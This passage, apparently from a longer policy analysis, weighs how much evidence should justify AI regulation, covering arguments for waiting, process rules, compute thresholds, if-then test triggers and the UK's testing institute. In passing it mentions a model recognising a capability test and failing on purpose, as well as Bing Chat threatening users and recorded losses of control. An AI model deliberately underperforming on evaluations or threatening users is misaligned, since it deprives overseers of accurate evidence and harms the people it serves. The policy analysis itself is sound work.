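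A legislature only needs to know whether q is above or below the figure in the table. The duty to test and report is worth passing at a much lower probability of danger than the other rule, even though it prevents only a tenth as much damage, because little is lost if the danger turns out not to exist. The figures in the right-hand column are lower for both rules because there is little point in waiting for a study that probably won't come.

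### The argument for waiting

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers published a short statement on how evidence should guide AI law. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. Their argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs roughly as follows:

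1. A demanding AI law is expensive and hard to undo.
2. Nobody knows how likely the harms it targets are.
3. A law against a badly understood risk may do more harm than good.
4. Therefore a legislature should have strong evidence before it passes a demanding law.

Colorado is a counterexample to the first premise, since its legislature replaced the 2024 Act before the state had enforced any of it. But companies had already spent two years preparing for the Act, and a law that has operated for a decade is harder to remove. A legislature can reduce this problem by giving a law an expiry date, as the federal draft of June 2026 did for its main frontier duties.

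Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, and Sayash Kapoor defend the second premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government must justify the restrictions it places on people, and that a probability can justify them only if it comes from a sound method. Insurers have such a method because they can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable method for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

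Estimates of the risk therefore have to rely on judgement, and they vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

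Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring method, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher. They assume that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, tens of thousands of forecasts would probably be enough, because most of the luck would cancel out, but few forecasters will ever make that many.

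The essay is persuasive about extinction but less so about the harms covered by the frontier laws, which start at about 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Large cyberattacks have happened, so an analyst has at least a poor reference class. OpenAI's 80 or more recorded losses of control are a weaker guide to disastrous ones than small asteroids are to large ones, because no known law connects the two frequencies and the models change every few months.

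If nobody can justify an estimate of 10 per cent for the risk of catastrophe, nobody can justify one in a million either, so a sceptic can't use the lack of a good estimate to show that the danger is negligible.

The third premise has the same weakness. A frontier law could do harm, for instance by keeping a useful model from the people who defend hospital networks, but the statement includes no estimate of how likely or how large such harms are. Someone who demands strong evidence that AI is dangerous should also expect some evidence that regulation would do harm.

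Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to demanding laws, which the statement calls "highly committal" without defining the term. Most existing frontier rules fall between a ban on releasing a model, which surely qualifies, and a one-page registration form, which surely doesn't.

### The baseline for marginal risk

The statement also recommends that researchers study AI's marginal risk over existing technology, which is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for existing dangers. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further, saying governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

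The answer depends heavily on the baseline used to measure risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models or other technologies. Suppose attackers succeed 2 per cent of the time without AI, and each new model raises the previous rate by a fifth. Each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the rate is about 12 per cent. A legislature that uses marginal risk should therefore set the baseline at a time before the models existed.

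Under discrimination law, the legality of a hiring practice depends mostly on its effect on applicants and whether the job justifies it, not on whether it improves on the practice it replaced. An employer whose software gives women an impact ratio of 0.53 therefore gains little by showing that its human recruiters used to produce a ratio of 0.50.

### Casper and colleagues on biased evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the evidence a legislature waits for is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

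Researchers also learn most about what is easiest to measure. They can usually spot a model's openly hostile remarks about a group, and developers can train the model to stop making them. The same model may still describe men and women in subtly different terms, which is harder to detect. Most social effects are even harder to detect because they depend on how people use a model outside the laboratory.

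A record without failures can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the method used earlier for clean test results, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have also exploited calls for more evidence, funding doubtful science and then citing the resulting uncertainty as a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had links to AI companies that it did not list. Readers deserved to know about those links, but they don't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues describe its supporters as a diverse group.

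They therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on an ingredient in food law. A process rule limits how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because the rule produces some of the missing knowledge. In the formula, e may stay close to zero until a law raises it.

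Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most of them require developers to put information in writing, which companies otherwise have a reason to avoid. One legal guide they quote warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. If the law requires the document, failing to produce it is a violation, and a court can compare one developer's precautions with another's.

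### Process rules in practice

Colorado's experience suggests that process rules can be burdensome. The 2024 Act consisted largely of assessments, notices and reports, and businesses objected to them enough to lobby against the Act for two years. The total burden was large because the Act covered so many companies. Casper and colleagues' measures are much easier to defend, since they mainly cover a few very large developers that already do much of this work.

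Governments have costs as well. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They think the benefits probably far exceed this. Frontier developers would file far fewer reports, but the office receiving them would still need enough money to read them.

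Companies can also comply on paper without changing anything, or ignore the rule. New York City's audit law is a process rule, and few employers visibly comply with it. The California report attributes this to the law letting each employer decide whether it is covered. A compute threshold is better in this respect because outsiders may be able to check whether a developer meets it. The report also notes low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, where the people filing reports have far less to lose than a developer does.

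The most serious objection is that a process rule may not produce usable evidence. SB 53 requires developers to summarise their tests, but it can't ensure that those tests predict what a model will do in real use. Its duty to report incidents barely covered the intrusions of 2026. The working group's advice may have contributed. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrowly defined set of reportable harms and widening it later, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones. That is reasonable when officials already know which events matter, but the most informative events of 2026 injured nobody, so a narrow definition based on harm left them out.

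Attorney-client privilege could also weaken the documentation effect. In *Mobley v. Workday*, it kept the vendor's bias tests from the applicants. A frontier developer could try to claim the same privilege for its safety tests, so a law that relies on documents needs to specify which ones the company must hand over.

These objections don't defeat the case for process rules, but they weaken the claim that not knowing the risk is always a reason to adopt them. A process rule deserves support before the risk is measured if it covers few companies, if outsiders can tell which companies are covered, and if somebody is ready to use the results. One reason to write a review date into the law is that evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice is still limited, which Bengio and colleagues attribute partly to how little incident reporting and monitoring there is.

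### The narrowing of the dispute

The two sides were closer than their dispute suggests. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and they favoured a registry of capable models and reports of adverse events. Casper and colleagues objected mainly that the statement gave regulators no particular role in these measures and set milestones too vague for anyone to know when they had been reached. One milestone was a taxonomy of risks, which arguably existed already.

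By June 2025 the positions were closer. Five of the seventeen signatories worked on the California report, which favoured rules that generate evidence. The report pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor then joined the writing group of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. That report recommends no policies, so their work on it shows agreement about the state of the science more than about law.

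The two sides now largely agree that governments should require developers to disclose more. They have not settled how much evidence should justify a rule that stops a developer from doing something, and neither has proposed a figure or a test.

### The demand for evidence in discrimination law

Opponents of regulation have also demanded evidence of harms that are easy to measure. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". Casper and colleagues quote him as saying there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it.

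Any shortage of evidence about discrimination by AI hiring tools is mostly due to employers and vendors keeping their records private. The adverse impact in particular positions screened with pymetrics' tools became known only because the company shared its data.

A legislator who hears that there is no evidence of a harm should ask whether anyone has been able to look for it. For hiring, a duty to disclose selection rates would resolve the question Helberg raises within a year or two. For catastrophic risk, disclosure would help but leave much of the uncertainty, because developers don't know how large the risk is either.

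### Precaution against irreversible harm

The moderate form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. It gives extra weight to D in the formula when the damage is irreversible, as with deaths in an epidemic.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of the early internet that the chance to build in safety doesn't last indefinitely. The internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Courts convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained after the internet became a commercial network that would have been very expensive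 to redesign.

The example is a good argument for early attention to security, but it also shows why people worry about early mistakes. If early choices are hard to reverse, a badly drafted law could be as difficult to undo as a badly designed network. A stronger form of the precautionary principle would forbid any action that might end in catastrophe. That gives no guidance, because we can imagine almost any choice leading to catastrophe, including a ban on a model that would have found the flaws in a hospital's network before attackers did.

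Precaution is easiest to apply when only one of the options is irreversible. A company that offers a model through its own service can later add safeguards or withdraw the model, but a company that publishes the model's weights can't recall the copies. If a dangerous model is about to become freely downloadable, a six-month delay has drawbacks, but the company can still publish or withhold the weights afterward.

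Yet Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on open models as their example of a policy that imposes a substantial and uneven burden. Startups and researchers who depend on free models would bear the burden of a precaution that protects everybody. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban based on someone's estimate of the chance of extinction, but it doesn't rule out a temporary delay based on a specific test result.

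### Training compute as a proxy

A legislature that can't measure danger directly needs another way to decide whom a rule covers. The EU and the American states use training compute thresholds. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues said there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor measure of risk but defend its use in process rules, such as reporting duties. Suppose 30 models exceed a compute threshold and five of them are dangerous. A reporting duty that costs $1 million per model wastes $25 million on the harmless ones, while a ban on release that costs $200 million per model wastes $5 billion on them. A compute threshold is therefore tolerable for the reporting duty but very hard to defend for the ban. Neither law would cover a dangerous model below the threshold, so neither should be the only protection.

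The California report compares the alternatives by asking when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it:

| Basis of the threshold | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Before training | Small companies can build risky models |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Says little about how people will use the model |
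| Results of risk tests | After development | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users or type of use | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

The report concludes that compute works best as a simple first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and that officials should be able to replace compute with another measure as well as change the threshold. This would suit SB 53 better than a fixed threshold, because under that Act a state agency can only recommend that the legislature make a change.

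### If-then rules

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can sometimes agree on what to do if it does. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Several developers have made similar commitments in their safety frameworks.

Anthropic's policy in early 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In February the company warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model might need them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, even though no one had shown that they were.

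A legislature that wrote such a rule would have to decide this point in advance. Suppose a statute names a simulated hospital network, has a public institute run the test, and sets the trigger at a success rate of 40 per cent. If a model reaches the trigger, its developer must verify the identity of anyone who uses it for hacking tasks and may not publish the weights for a year. The statute could require safeguards only if the test shows that the rate is above 40 per cent, or it could require them unless the test shows that the rate is below 40 per cent:

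| Test result | 95 per cent interval | Safeguards if shown to be above 40% | Safeguards unless shown to be below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 successes in 20 attempts | 12 to 54% | No | Yes |
| 60 successes in 200 attempts | 24 to 37% | No | No |
| 15 successes in 20 attempts | 51 to 91% | Yes | Yes |

The two versions give different results only for the first model. Under the stricter version, its developer could pay for another 180 attempts, which would total about $30,000 if each cost as much as a Zero Energy run, and might then avoid the safeguards. That possibility gives developers the same incentive to test carefully as the "cannot rule out" rule does, but it doesn't address a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose.

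An if-then rule also saves time. A legislature that shared AISI's expectation that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy could have passed a rule tied to that test with little apparent downside, since it would not have expected the rule to be triggered. The response would then have been ready when the prediction failed.

The trigger is hard to choose. A test on a simulated network without human defenders may set off the rule too early, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. The required response may also be out of date by the time it applies. An agency should therefore be able to replace the test if it publishes its reasons, while the legislature keeps control of the consequences. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 give companies more freedom, because each company writes its own triggers and responses.

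### The United Kingdom's testing institute

The UK has done more to measure the danger than to legislate against it. It created an institute, AISI, to test frontier models, but passed no law on them. When Casper and colleagues checked governments against their list of 15 measures in February 2025, they credited the UK with one, the creation of the institute. The EU had nine in full and five in part. They noted that a British bill might appear within a few months, but the government's update on AI in September 2026 still listed no such bill. That month a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law.

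The British approach fits the argument for waiting better than doing nothing does, because the government has paid for research that might end the wait. The approach has worked well in some respects. AISI's tests on simulated networks provide some of the best public evidence of what models can do, and legislators elsewhere can use the results. Building the institute also committed the country to very little, since AISI could change its tests without amending a statute.

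An institute that works through partnerships with developers learns mainly what a model does in a test. Hugging Face itself noticed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. A testing institute without legal powers can't require a company to search its records for such events or to report them. A British test result also doesn't oblige anyone to act. When two models solved Zero Energy, the government could warn organisations to improve their defences, but no frontier law required the developer to do anything.

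The UK also benefits from other countries' laws. A developer that sells the same model in London and Paris has to assess it for the EU, and British users get some of the protection. The UK therefore loses less by waiting, but this wouldn't be true if every government waited.

### The rules each argument supports

The arguments for waiting, for collecting evidence through law and for precaution conflict less once they are applied to particular rules:

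| Kind of rule | Argument for waiting | Argument from biased evidence | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing institute | For | For | For, but too weak alone |
| Disclosure and incident reports | For, if the burden is modest | Strongly for | For |
| Independent audits | Depends on cost and on the quality of auditors | For | For |
| Safeguards after a fixed trigger | For agreeing on them in advance | Neutral; the tests would supply evidence | For, with the burden of proof on the developer |
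| Temporary delay in publishing weights | Against, without strong evidence | Accepts that ignorance may justify waiting | For, if a test gives specific grounds |
| Permanent ban on a class of models | Against | Accepts that ignorance may justify waiting | Weak, since the ban may also do lasting harm |

None of the three arguments supports waiting until the risk has been measured before requiring disclosure from the largest developers. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" is harder to judge, because it restricted what developers could release without setting a measurable threshold. A legislature that wanted the power to stop a release could tie that power to a named test, limit how long a delay may last, and let the developer challenge the result with more trials.
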